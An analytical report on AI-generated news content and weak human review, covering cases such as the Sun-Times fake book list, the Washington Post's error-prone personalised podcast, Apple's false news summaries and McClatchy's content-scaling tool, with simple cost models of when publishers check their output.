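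A simpler failure followed in July 2026, when ESPN published an AI-written recap of the Houston Rockets' 97–86 win over the Denver Nuggets in a Summer League basketball game under the headline "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win". The headline stayed up from Saturday to Monday, when ESPN replaced it with "Thornton sparks Rockets in over Nuggets", which it then had to fix too. In Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026), a spokesperson blamed both headlines on an editor's mistakes and said that an editor reads every article and publishes it by hand.

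By ESPN's account, the software was not at fault, but the review still failed. The editor either wrote a headline that named the wrong winner or missed one, although the score was in the article. Two known failures in nearly two years are too few to call the review nominal, especially since ESPN publishes recaps in several sports. But they show that knowing "an editor reads every article" gives readers little idea of what share of errors the editors catch.

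Major League Soccer was more open. It ran AI recaps with a notice that no editor had reviewed them, so readers could at least decide how far to trust them. A spokesperson later told Awful Announcing that this was a dry run and that a person would review each recap if the league used the technology widely.

### Reviewers who did not exist

In November 2023, Futurism reported that several authors credited on *Sports Illustrated*'s product reviews did not exist. One, Drew Ortiz, had supposedly grown up in a farmhouse, and another, Sora Tanaka, supposedly loved to try different foods and drinks. Their photographs were reportedly for sale on a website that offers AI-generated headshots.

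The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, replied that the reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce. According to Arena's statement, quoted in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), AdVon had assured Arena that people wrote and edited all the articles and that it ran software on everything to detect plagiarism and AI text. AdVon had also let writers use pen names to protect their privacy. Arena said it did not condone the pen names, and it removed the articles and ended the partnership. Two people had told Futurism that AI had generated the content.

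Arena's statement does not establish who wrote the reviews. Arena called the allegation inaccurate after an "initial investigation", but the evidence it offered was the word of the supplier, AdVon, which had an obvious interest in the answer. A publisher that had edited the reviews itself would have had better evidence, such as drafts, notes or a conversation with a writer.

The invented authors are a problem even if people wrote every word. A pen name can protect a writer's privacy without a made-up life story. One reviewer's biography said he had "spent much of his life outdoors" and would guide readers to the best products, and a reader choosing camping equipment would take that as a reason to trust him. Arena said it continually monitored its partners and was in the middle of a review when the story broke. But an editor who had asked to phone any of these reviewers would have discovered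 the problem in a day.

### A supplement nobody edited

More people handled the summer supplement in the *Chicago Sun-Times* than any of these articles, and people at nearly every stage have explained what they did. The supplement, called "Heat Index", offered 303 things to do, taste and try. King Features, a division of the magazine publisher Hearst, sold it to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed it on 15 May 2025 and the *Sun-Times* on 18 May.

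Its list of 15 summer books began with *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende that she never wrote. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that the first real book was the eleventh entry, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

The rest of the supplement had similar faults. An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies and her research paper. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the first news report on the affair, said that a search of the journal returned nothing under her name and that the university's website mentioned only a student with the same name. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, tracked down Mark Ellison, whom the supplement quoted as a national park official. He runs his own company, had never worked for the park service and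 had never spoken to the writer. Cornell University told them it did not employ a food anthropologist quoted in another article.

The writer was Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago. He told Beres and Warzel that he usually checked his sources but had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and had not checked the answers. He freelanced late at night, after a day job that included editing and proofreading for AT&T, and had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. None of this excuses the list, and Buscaglia did not claim that it did. But at such rates, a writer who checks every fact may earn very little per hour, so a buyer should not assume the facts have been checked.

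Buscaglia put the supplement together in February, and it appeared in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Unlike the earthquake reports and match recaps, it did not have to be published quickly, and somebody could have read it during the roughly three months before it ran.

### Who could have stopped it?

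King Features had the best opportunity to check Buscaglia's work. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had sent in his first draft and that the company apparently accepted it without substantive changes. In *Fictional fiction*, an AP report, Bauder (2025) could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing his work. The company said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. It stopped working with him.

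A ban on AI is not a check, though. It depends on the freelancer's honesty, and it would not have stopped a human writer from getting ten titles wrong. Whoever received the draft could have tested it very cheaply. With 10 false titles among 15, an editor who looked up just two at random would have had only this chance of picking two real books:

(5 ÷ 15) × (4 ÷ 14) = 0.095

So two quick searches would have exposed the list about nine times out of ten.

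King Features may have relied on past experience. Defector reports that the company had produced a similar summer insert in 2023, with Buscaglia's byline on at least one item. If nobody had complained about that insert, editors would have had little reason to check the next one more closely.

The *Sun-Times* circulation department licensed the supplement to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, and trusted King Features to edit it to the newspaper's own standard. Melissa Bell, who runs the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, later counted her quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes that led to the failure. Victor Lim, another Chicago Public Media executive, told 404 Media that the company had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features. Its staff had "falsely made the assumption" that a supplier in the newspaper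 business would already have edited them.

The *Sun-Times* said in a statement quoted by Popverse that the supplement went into the paper "without review from our editorial team". *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025) reports that the newsroom's union said its members had not known about it. The *Inquirer*'s newsroom had no part in editing or producing its version either, and its editor called the use of AI a serious breach of company policy. The journalists who knew that policy never saw the pages, so they had no chance to object.

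Even an editor who had read the supplement might not have been able to correct it. Bayne writes in a personal newsletter that newspapers often buy such content under contracts that require them to run it unchanged. It is unclear whether this contract had such a clause. If it did, the newspaper would have had to do its checking before signing or be prepared to discard content it had paid for.

Both newspapers made the gap worse by hiding the supplier. The *Chicago Sun-Times* cover carried the paper's name and the title "Heat Index" but did not name King Features. The *Inquirer* also put its own name on the cover. Readers had good reason to think the newsrooms had produced the supplement, which made the false books a scandal for the papers as well as for King Features.

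Commentators disagreed about who should have checked the content. In *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, Kennedy (2025) does not really blame the newspapers' editors, because the supplement came from a respected media organisation, which should have edited it thoroughly. Mark Jacob, a former editor at the *Chicago Tribune*, told Axios that news outlets should carefully review anything that goes out under their brand.

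Kennedy is right that the supplier should do the detailed work. It would be wasteful for every client to recheck 303 recommendations, and newspapers do not recheck every AP story either. But a client can rely on a supplier to edit only if it knows that the supplier does so, and the *Sun-Times* appears never to have asked. It also had a local warning in 2012, when it and the *Tribune* both dropped a supplier called Journatic after accusations of plagiarism and false bylines.

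A series of checks can catch most errors if each check is actually done. Suppose the writer, the supplier and the newspaper each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. Then about 6% of errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get through all three. If each skips its check and relies on the other two, every error gets through. An outsider can't tell these arrangements apart, and adding more checkers may even make everyone involved more confident. The 6% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, which they rarely are, since a newspaper editor who trusts the supplier will read its pages less closely.

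A book blogger noticed the list on Monday 19 May, four days after the *Inquirer* had printed it. When a colleague alerted Bell the next morning, she thought the picture of the page was itself an AI-generated joke. Bell wrote in her apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, that "at every step in the process, people made choices to allow this to happen." Several of those people chose to leave the reading to someone else. The *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the edition and removed the section from its electronic version. Its new policy requires licensed content to show where it came from, and a standards team must review that content with newsroom editors. The review requirement matters most because it gives the job to particular people.

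### Two teams in one company

A publisher can create the same gap without a supplier if its technical or commercial staff publish articles its editors do not see. Politico's product team, for instance, released AI-written material outside the newsroom's control.

In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that the websites of Ventures Media, which publishes *Elle*, *Marie Claire* and *Forbes* in Belgium, listed journalists who had AI-generated portraits and did not exist anywhere else. One of them, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of the articles that *Marie Claire Belgique* had published that year, and two others were credited with more than half of those at *Elle Belgium*. According to Tobitt, an executive said the technology team was running a limited test, separate from the editorial team, with articles that AI had created entirely and that nobody had "editorially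 reviewed".

From a reader's point of view, the test was not limited, since it supplied about half of a magazine's online articles. Its separation from the editorial team, which the executive offered as reassurance, was the problem, because the articles appeared under the magazine's name without being checked by the people who normally check what it publishes. Ventures Media then replaced the invented names with the names of the magazines and added a notice saying that the editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI-generated content. The editors may have gone back and read it all, but if they did not, the notice was false.

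A real reporter's byline can also mislead readers about who checked a story. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Cleveland, found her name on a Cleveland.com story that had appeared during her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed a word of it. The website said it had added her byline by mistake and reassigned the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and says that staff review the results.

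In July 2023, G/O Media, which then owned Gizmodo, published an automated article that was at least easy to recognise, because its byline was "Gizmodo Bot". The article, a chronological list of *Star Wars* films and programmes, appeared on io9, Gizmodo's science fiction section, and was not in the right order. James Whitbrook, io9's deputy editor, said publicly that he had learned of it about ten minutes before it appeared and that nobody at io9 had edited or published it. Gizmodo's own journalists had listed CNET's errors less than six months earlier. io9's writers probably knew more about *Star Wars* than anyone else in the company, but ten minutes was hardly long enough for them to check the list.

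## Why do AI podcasts, video recaps and news summaries go out unchecked?

When software makes a podcast or summary for one person on request, the item does not exist until that person opens the app, so an editor cannot get even the ten minutes' warning that io9 had.

If 10,000 people all heard the same five-minute news podcast, one editor could check it for everyone. If each person got their own episode every day, an editor listening for eight hours a day would get through only 96 of them. The publisher would need more than 100 editors to hear each episode once, and far more to compare the episodes with the source articles. Every listener would also have to wait for an editor to finish.

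With personalised output, people can therefore review only the system and a sample of what it produces. Sampling shows roughly how often the system makes mistakes, but mistakes in the unreviewed episodes still reach listeners. The tests before launch are the last chance to prevent those mistakes, so it matters a lot how the publisher acts on the results.

These products also start from material that somebody has already checked, such as a newspaper article or a news alert, so a publisher might assume that most of the checking is done. But the earlier check doesn't cover errors that a language model adds when it rewrites the material.

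### The Washington Post's personal podcast

On 10 December 2025 The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app. The software picks about four top stories based on the user's reading and listening history, and two AI hosts discuss each for less than two minutes, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Users can choose the topics, the voices and a length of four to eight minutes. The episode changes during the day as the news does, so even one user may not hear the same version twice.

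Bailey Kattleman, The Washington Post's head of product and design, described how the paper makes its AI podcast in *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025), a story by the American public broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public. One language model turns an article into a short script, and a second checks the script for accuracy. The system then joins the scripts together, and a synthetic voice reads them. The process she described had no step for an editor.

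People did review the system's scripts before its release, and they failed most of them. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, described an internal account of three rounds of tests. Testers marked each script as a pass or a fail, which for the newsroom meant publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed.

The company had told testers to fail any script they had doubts about, so the failure rate overstates the share of scripts with definite errors. Some scripts may have failed because of their tone. But newspaper editors also hold back stories they have doubts about, so the rate is a reasonable guide to how many scripts the newsroom would have refused to publish.

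It is unclear whether each script in the tests covered one story or a whole episode. If it covered one story, the results for listeners would be worse than the failure rate suggests. Suppose the testers' caution doubled the rate, and only 34% of scripts really deserved to fail. If failures were independent, the chance that all four stories in an episode were sound would be:

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.19

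So about four episodes in five would still contain at least one bad script.

The internal review also concluded that more small changes to the prompt, the written instructions the model follows, were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended releasing the podcast. It planned to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain mistakes. The team may have had bigger changes in mind than new prompts, but the Post released the podcast before making them.

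Red Ventures had also seen poor test results, but CNET could have spent longer editing each article. The Post couldn't do that with a podcast it assembled for each listener, so its test results were a stronger reason to wait.

### What listeners and reporters had to check

Staff were reporting mistakes within 48 hours. Four people at the Post told Tani (2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*) that some were mispronounced names, but that the podcast also invented or misattributed quotations and presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us". In messages obtained by Darcy (2025, *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’*), one employee asked, "What are the guardrails to ensure accuracy in this podcast?"

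The main guardrail was the second language model, and it had evidently let invented quotations through. A much simpler program could have caught many of them by checking whether the quoted words appeared in the original article. It would not have caught a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, or an opinion wrongly presented as the Post's own.

The Post left the rest of the checking to its audience. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" by comparing the podcast with its source material. That would mean reading about four articles after each episode, so the podcast would save no time. Kattleman hoped to attract younger listeners who were on the move, and they can't easily look things up. In practice, Post journalists found the errors. They knew the stories well because their newsroom had written them.

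The Post defended the podcast as a beta, a trial release to real users. "This is how products get built and developed in the digital age," a spokesperson said, adding that a product is launched properly only if it succeeds with customers. Beta testing is a good way to find faults that a small team would miss, but it relies on users to recognise them. Users can tell when an app crashes, but an invented quotation sounds the same as a real one. The Post's own testers had also already found the problems.

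Kattleman told Digiday that the Post team would judge the podcast's success by how often listeners came back and how much they engaged with it. Those measures wouldn't reveal a false quotation that listeners didn't notice, though the team had also built an algorithm that scored the podcast for accuracy, attribution and how engaging it was.

The Washington Post Guild, the staff union, pointed out that the newspaper corrects errors in its articles and asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". Correcting a personalised podcast is difficult even for a publisher that wants to. The Post would need a record of what each listener heard and a way to reach those who heard the mistake. With an article, it can add a correction to the page, where later readers will see it.

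The Post could have personalised the podcast and still checked most of it. Suppose it had written five scripts for each of 50 stories a day, in styles to suit different hosts, and reused them for every listener. At two minutes each, the 250 scripts would take just over eight hours to hear. A few editors could check them against the articles, and only the selection and the links between stories would go unchecked. It is unclear whether the Post's system reused scripts like this. If it did, the size of the audience didn't justify leaving out the editors.

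A simpler choice for the Post would have been one AI-read episode for everybody. A product manager at a rival publisher told Tani that users often ask for personalisation. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute disagreed, saying people worry about missing important stories when software chooses their news. If he is right, the Post gave up checking episodes for a feature that many listeners do not want.

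The Post kept the podcast going after the test results leaked, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. In February 2026, the Post cut more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff and cancelled its main podcast, *Post Reports*. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* cites reports that only two members of the audio team remained. There is no sign that the AI podcast caused these cuts, but they removed many of the people best able to judge its scripts. MIT Sloan Management Review's May 2026 podcast episode, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*, still describes the personalised podcasts as an experiment. The Post does not seem to have announced a full launch or a withdrawal.

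### Apple's rewritten news alerts

The Post at least chose to put its own journalism through a language model, whereas Apple did it to other organisations' work. Apple's notification summaries, part of its Apple Intelligence AI features, condense several alerts from one app into a single sentence on the user's screen.

In December 2024 one of these summaries falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Some BBC readers saw it beside the BBC's logo, as though the broadcaster had written it. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, mentions another case, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, was summarized as "Netanyahu arrested".

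Nobody at the BBC or Apple could have read the sentence first. The language model runs on the phone itself, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, and summarises whichever alerts the owner has not yet read. If a publisher sends ten alerts in a day, there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so an editor who approved all ten would still not know which summary a particular reader would see.

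After the BBC complained in December, Apple replied in January 2025 that an update would make it clearer when text was an AI summary. It also encouraged users to report any "unexpected" summary, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). But a false summary may look ordinary, and a reader who expects Netanyahu's arrest after hearing about the warrant has no reason to report a summary announcing it. Apple had not disclosed how many reports it received, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025).

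A label would not have solved the BBC's problem either, since readers would know who wrote the sentence but not whether it was true. The BBC had its reputation at stake but could not prevent the next error, so it could only collect examples and complain. It asked for an urgent fix, and later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the alerts to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That would amount to a permanent ban, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never make a mistake. Human editors could not meet that condition either. Asking Apple to publish an error rate would have been more useful, because news organisations could then have decided whether to accept it.

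Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of its phone software in July 2025 and released them to all users of compatible phones that September. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) says that users could now choose whether to get them for news apps, and that the summaries appeared in italics with a note naming Apple Intelligence. Users could also report a problem. The setting for news summaries carried a red warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

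The Post used the same last two words in its podcast notice a few months later. Following them is no more practical on a phone's lock screen, where a reader can verify a summary only by opening the alerts it was meant to replace.

The new summaries may well be more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week across all his apps, but could not remember any since the feature returned. It also found no reports of new controversies in the first month. This is one person's experience, though, and complaints would also fall if fewer people turned the summaries on. Apple said little about what it had changed.

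Outsiders cannot see the summaries on people's phones, but they can still test the model. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, ran made-up texts through it using the tools that Apple gives app developers. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model added an association that was not in the text 15% of the time. A Google model about a third of its size did so 6% of the time. The researchers chose ambiguous situations on purpose, so 15% is not an estimate of how often real news summaries are wrong. But the smaller model's lower rate suggests that having to fit the model onto a phone does not fully explain the errors.

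### Recaps and podcasts that somebody could have checked

Amazon's recaps were much easier to check. In November 2025, Prime Video introduced AI-made video recaps of earlier seasons. Amazon said the software analyses the plot, picks clips and joins them with music and an AI narrator. Each recap was the same for every viewer. The trial covered only five series, and Amazon made the recaps in advance, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is trialing using AI to generate recaps* (2025).

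The recap of *Fallout*, a drama set after a nuclear war, placed flashbacks from 2077 in the 1950s. Thurrott, a technology news site, reports that the recap also misdescribed the end of the season as one main character telling another to "die or join him". The date error is understandable for software, because the series gives its future a 1950s look, but anyone who had followed the plot would have noticed it.

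Viewers did notice, and in December Amazon apparently removed all the recaps, not just the faulty one, according to Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout*. It is unclear whether anyone at Amazon had watched the *Fallout* recap before its release. If someone had, the check was poor. If not, Amazon left its viewers to do a job that one employee who knew the five series could probably have done in a day or two. Viewers caught the mistake because *Fallout* has devoted fans who knew the story and were about to watch the second season. A mistake in the recap of a less popular series might have stayed up much longer.

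Inception Point AI, an American start-up, also makes a single version of each item for everyone, but it produces far more items. Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025) reports that each episode takes about an hour to generate, costs $1 and makes a profit if 20 people listen. Subjects range from pollen forecasts to celebrity biographies. The company had eight employees, only four of whom worked on content, according to Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week*.

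Jeanine Wright, the company's chief executive, described its review policy in TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*. Staff listen to episodes about "hard politics or hard news" before publication. For other episodes, the company picks topics it expects the software to handle well and uses several language models to check for fabrications. When the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the system produced an episode about his death because it already had a biography series on him. Staff listened to the Kirk episodes before publication.

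Inception Point was fairly open about giving the riskiest subjects the most attention, which makes sense, but errors on other subjects can also do harm. An invented crime in a celebrity's biography would be as false and damaging as one in a political report, and under Wright's policy it could be published without anyone hearing it first.

Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* reviews 19 Inception Point episodes, 202 minutes in total, and reports startling groans, words repeated at random and sentences that made no sense. These faults are good evidence that nobody listened to those episodes before release, since a person would have caught them without looking anything up, but they are little help in judging whether the facts were right. The company's hosts tell listeners that they are AI, but not whether a person has checked the episode.

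The same 19 episodes averaged 10.6 minutes, which suggests that 3,000 would run for about 530 hours. Listening to them all once would take 13 or 14 people working 40 hours a week, several times the content staff. If reviewers earned $20 an hour, listening to each episode would add about $3.50 to the $1 it costs to make. The company would then need about 90 listeners per episode to break even instead of 20, and many of its niche programmes might never attract that many.

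Inception Point could have checked every episode by making fewer of them or hiring more people. A publisher can usually delay a biography by a day for review without losing its audience. The Post could not have checked every episode of a podcast that it wrote anew for each listener, however many editors it hired.

Some producers leave the checking to software even when they publish very little. In February 2026, Podnews reported on *High Profile*, a new Dutch news podcast with a human host. Its producer said AI would write, research and fact-check the show. It comes out weekly, so there is plenty of time for someone to compare the script with its sources.

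## What do organisations gain by cutting back the checking?

A publisher pays for every check, including checks on items that turn out to be correct. When it publishes an error, readers and the people in the story usually bear most of the damage. A publisher can therefore save money by dropping a check that is well worth having overall, without anyone being careless or dishonest.

### When does a check pay?

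Let k be the cost of checking one item, and L the loss that the organisation itself bears for each serious error it publishes. As before, p is the share of items with a serious error and d is the catch rate. Each check stops an error with probability p × d, so it pays for the organisation when:

k < p × d × L

Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each item, so each check costs $5 (k). If 5% of items contain an error (p) and reviewers catch 80% of those errors (d), a check stops an error 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). The publisher therefore needs 25 checks on average, costing $125, to stop one error, so checking saves money only if a published error would cost more than $125.

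Suppose an error costs readers $1,000 in total, perhaps because a few of them act on a wrong interest rate, but costs the publisher only $50 in cancelled subscriptions and time spent on a correction.

Value of each check to readers = 0.04 × $1,000 = $40

Value of each check to the publisher = 0.04 × $50 = $2

The check would cost the publisher $5 an item and bring it a benefit of $2, so the publisher drops the check and saves a net $3 an item. Readers lose $40 an item. Economists call this loss an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it.

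The $50 may be an average. If one error in 20 causes a complaint that costs the publisher $1,000 and nobody notices the other 19, the average loss per error is still $50.

The same figures help explain nominal review. An editor who skims each item for one minute costs the publisher $0.50. If the skim catches 20% of errors, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × $50 = $0.50 per item. The skim therefore breaks even, while a proper check loses $3. It also lets the publisher keep promising readers a review.

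The cost of a publisher's error can fall on another business. The Stranger reports that the *Idaho Statesman*, a McClatchy newspaper, published an AI-compiled list that wrongly said Clairvoyant Brewing in Boise, Idaho, was closing. The brewery had announced its closure in January but then reached a deal with its landlord, and the newspaper had reported both events correctly. The brewery's co-owner said that sales had since been down by 20 to 50%, depending on the month. Some of that drop may have come from the January announcement, but people were still calling every week to ask whether the brewery was open. The newspaper presumably lost much less.

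Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters whose stories go into them rarely see them before publication. A reporter who had covered the brewery's deal would probably have caught the mistake at once.

A publisher can also reduce L without making fewer errors. It loses less from errors it does not have to announce. In contract talks with its unions, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting mistakes in AI-created work, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). Some publishers' income also depends less on a page's accuracy. CNET, for example, earned fees when readers signed up for credit cards.

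### Fewer errors and more articles

As software improves, p falls and each check is worth less. In the example, checking pays for the publisher only if at least 12.5% of items have a serious error, since 0.125 × 0.8 × $50 = $5. For readers, checking is worth its cost until p falls to about 0.6%. Between those two figures, the publisher gains by dropping a check that is still worth its cost to readers. Below 0.6%, dropping it is right for everyone, and AP's unread earnings stories may well have been in that range.

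The number of items does not appear in the formula, but the money at stake grows in proportion to it. On 1,000 items, dropping the check saves the publisher $3,000, and the cost to readers is $40,000. On 10,000 items, the saving is $30,000 and the cost to readers is $400,000.

Volume can also weaken the incentive to check each item. An article that brings in $3 of advertising is worth publishing if it costs almost nothing to generate, but not if checking it costs $5. A publisher with many such articles has to publish them unchecked or drop them.

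A scandal may also cost about the same however many errors it involves. A $50,000 scandal that follows 50 errors costs an average of $1,000 per error, which makes checking easily worth the money, but after 500 errors the average is $100 and checking is no longer worth it. The incentive to check is weaker still if a single bad error can start the scandal, because catching 80% of errors would still leave plenty that could start one.

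Publishers count higher output per editor as a gain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* that Christian Broughton, chief executive of *The Independent*, says the newspaper's AI tools have made its editors six times more productive. The figure refers to economic productivity, not necessarily the number of articles, but an editor who handled six times as many articles in the same hours would have a sixth of the time for each.

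### Why McClatchy wanted more stories

McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states. Its chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff that web traffic had fallen by 40% and blamed chatbots and the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports that executives also said revenue was $34 million lower than a year earlier.

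The company responded in early 2026 by introducing a "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's language model Claude, across many of its newsrooms. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how it works. An editor gives the tool the web addresses of one or more published McClatchy stories and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words, which may be bullet-point summaries, scripts for short videos or explainers with phrases chosen to rank well on Google. A *Miami Herald* story of nearly 1,100 words about weighing scales in supermarkets became a 212-word summary eight days later.

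Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, presented the tool to staff in March. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," he said. In publishing, inventory means advertising space, and every extra page creates more of it. The tool makes these pages from reporting the company has already paid for, so checking them may be one of the largest remaining costs.

The tool did bring in readers. It wrote four of McClatchy's five most-read articles in April, according to What's New in Publishing. But some of the articles offered readers very little. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania had reported that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. The tool turned this into an article for people searching for things to do on Memorial Day weekend, which correctly repeated that the museum was closed.

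McClatchy also wanted reporters' names on the new versions. Nelson said this was needed to show "authority" to Google, whose changes to its search results had greatly reduced publishers' traffic. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said reporters could not withdraw their bylines from the articles unless their contracts allowed it.

A byline shifts part of the harm from an error from the company to the reporter. If the tool gets a fact wrong, readers will blame the reporter, and sources may stop talking to them. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that 31 of the 35 union members at the *Sacramento Bee* told management in March that they would withhold their names. The *Bee* agreed not to use them, and stories there carried a line saying that the newspaper had produced them with AI assistance and an editor had edited them.

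### What happened to the review at McClatchy?

McClatchy's written rules required a human check throughout. Staff were told on the tool's information page that people must review its output before publication. CapRadio, a public radio station in Sacramento, reports that the *Bee*'s AI policy requires human editors to edit every story, including generated ones. RedState's *McClatchy News Gives in to the AI Content Ogre* (2026) reproduces a notice from some of the AI articles, which stated that McClatchy's journalists had reviewed and edited the text.

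At least one serious error got through human review. The reporters who wrote the original story were sent the *Bee* article that merged the experiences of different women in a story about sexual assault allegations. They missed the mistake, according to Setty. Somebody noticed it after publication, and the newspaper removed the line without a correction, apparently against company policy.

Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, disputed that this was an error. He said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. By his account, no correction was due. But who said what is one of the main facts in a story about sexual assault, and readers who had already seen the line would have had no way to know that the newspaper had changed it.

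The reporters who missed the mistake knew the story better than anyone else at the newspaper, so the case is weak evidence that the review was careless. It does show how McClatchy could require a check without paying for it. Several of its journalists told the reporter Mark Keierleber that they had to check and correct the tool's drafts on top of their existing work. A manager may then see k as zero, because the company hires nobody to do the checking. But the journalists have to spend less time reporting or read the drafts more quickly, and a quicker read lowers d.

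McClatchy made its use of AI harder for readers to see. On 7 April, the software stopped adding an AI notice to the explainers it wrote for Google, so staff had to insert one by hand. In the same month, the company took down the public AI guidelines on the *Miami Herald*'s website, according to TheWrap. It had promised in a notice headed *To our readers* that "transparency will always be the rule we live by". These changes did not alter the rule on review, but less disclosure probably reduces the damage an error does to the company.

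The contract talks are more direct evidence of what McClatchy wanted. In January 2026, the company returned a draft contract to its unions in the Pacific Northwest with a sentence crossed out that would have banned publishing any AI-created content without editorial review by a person. McClatchy suggested limiting the ban to content that AI had "substantially" created. A company may want flexibility for harmless uses such as weather reports, and McClatchy later agreed to human involvement in AI content based substantially on reporters' work. Still, its website told readers that it already followed the rule in the crossed-out sentence, and the company preferred not to be bound by it.

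### Google as a reason to keep reviewers

Working documents about the tool, posted on an open website in spring 2026, give a commercial reason for keeping the check, though it is unclear whether McClatchy formally adopted them. One of them, McClatchy's *Scaled Content Policy* (2026), covers Google's penalties for sites that generate many low-value pages to manipulate its search rankings. According to the policy, sites that Google penalised in March 2026 lost 50 to 80% of their search traffic. The policy calls human review mandatory and includes it, along with named bylines, in the company's defence against such a penalty.

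A penalty of this size can change the result of the cost model. Suppose a site earns $100,000 a month from search traffic, and a penalty would halve that for three months, a loss of $150,000. If leaving 10,000 articles unreviewed raised the chance of a penalty by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be $30,000, or $3 an article. Adding the $2 from ordinary errors brings the total to $5 an article, which equals the cost of a check.

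But the penalty gives a publisher little reason to check facts. The document lists the signs Google seems to look for, such as near-identical pages, missing author pages and publication at a speed the staff could not manage. None of them shows whether a statement is true, so an editor who rewrites the headline and adds a byline may satisfy Google as well as one who checks the article against the reporter's notes.

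The documents set demanding standards for review. McClatchy's *AI Tool Responsibility* requires the person who generated a draft to edit it and a second team member to review it. According to a McClatchy workflow map, one step of the tool, since halted, would have produced up to 15 pieces from a single run, adapting a story for three audiences on five platforms. If both people spent ten minutes on each piece, a run of 15 would have taken five hours of their combined time. The map lists poor performance on Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users, as a problem with this step, and does not mention errors.

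*AI Tool Responsibility* also requires an AI notice at the top of every article. If this rule covered the Google explainers, it still applied after the April change, but the software no longer added the notice, and a busy writer could easily forget to. An automatic fact-checker might have saved the reviewers some work, but McClatchy's *Claims Validation* largely specifies one that the company still had to develop.

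### The layoffs and the restructuring plan

On 10 September 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and other media workers at 17 publications. The *Miami Herald* lost 20 of them and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026).

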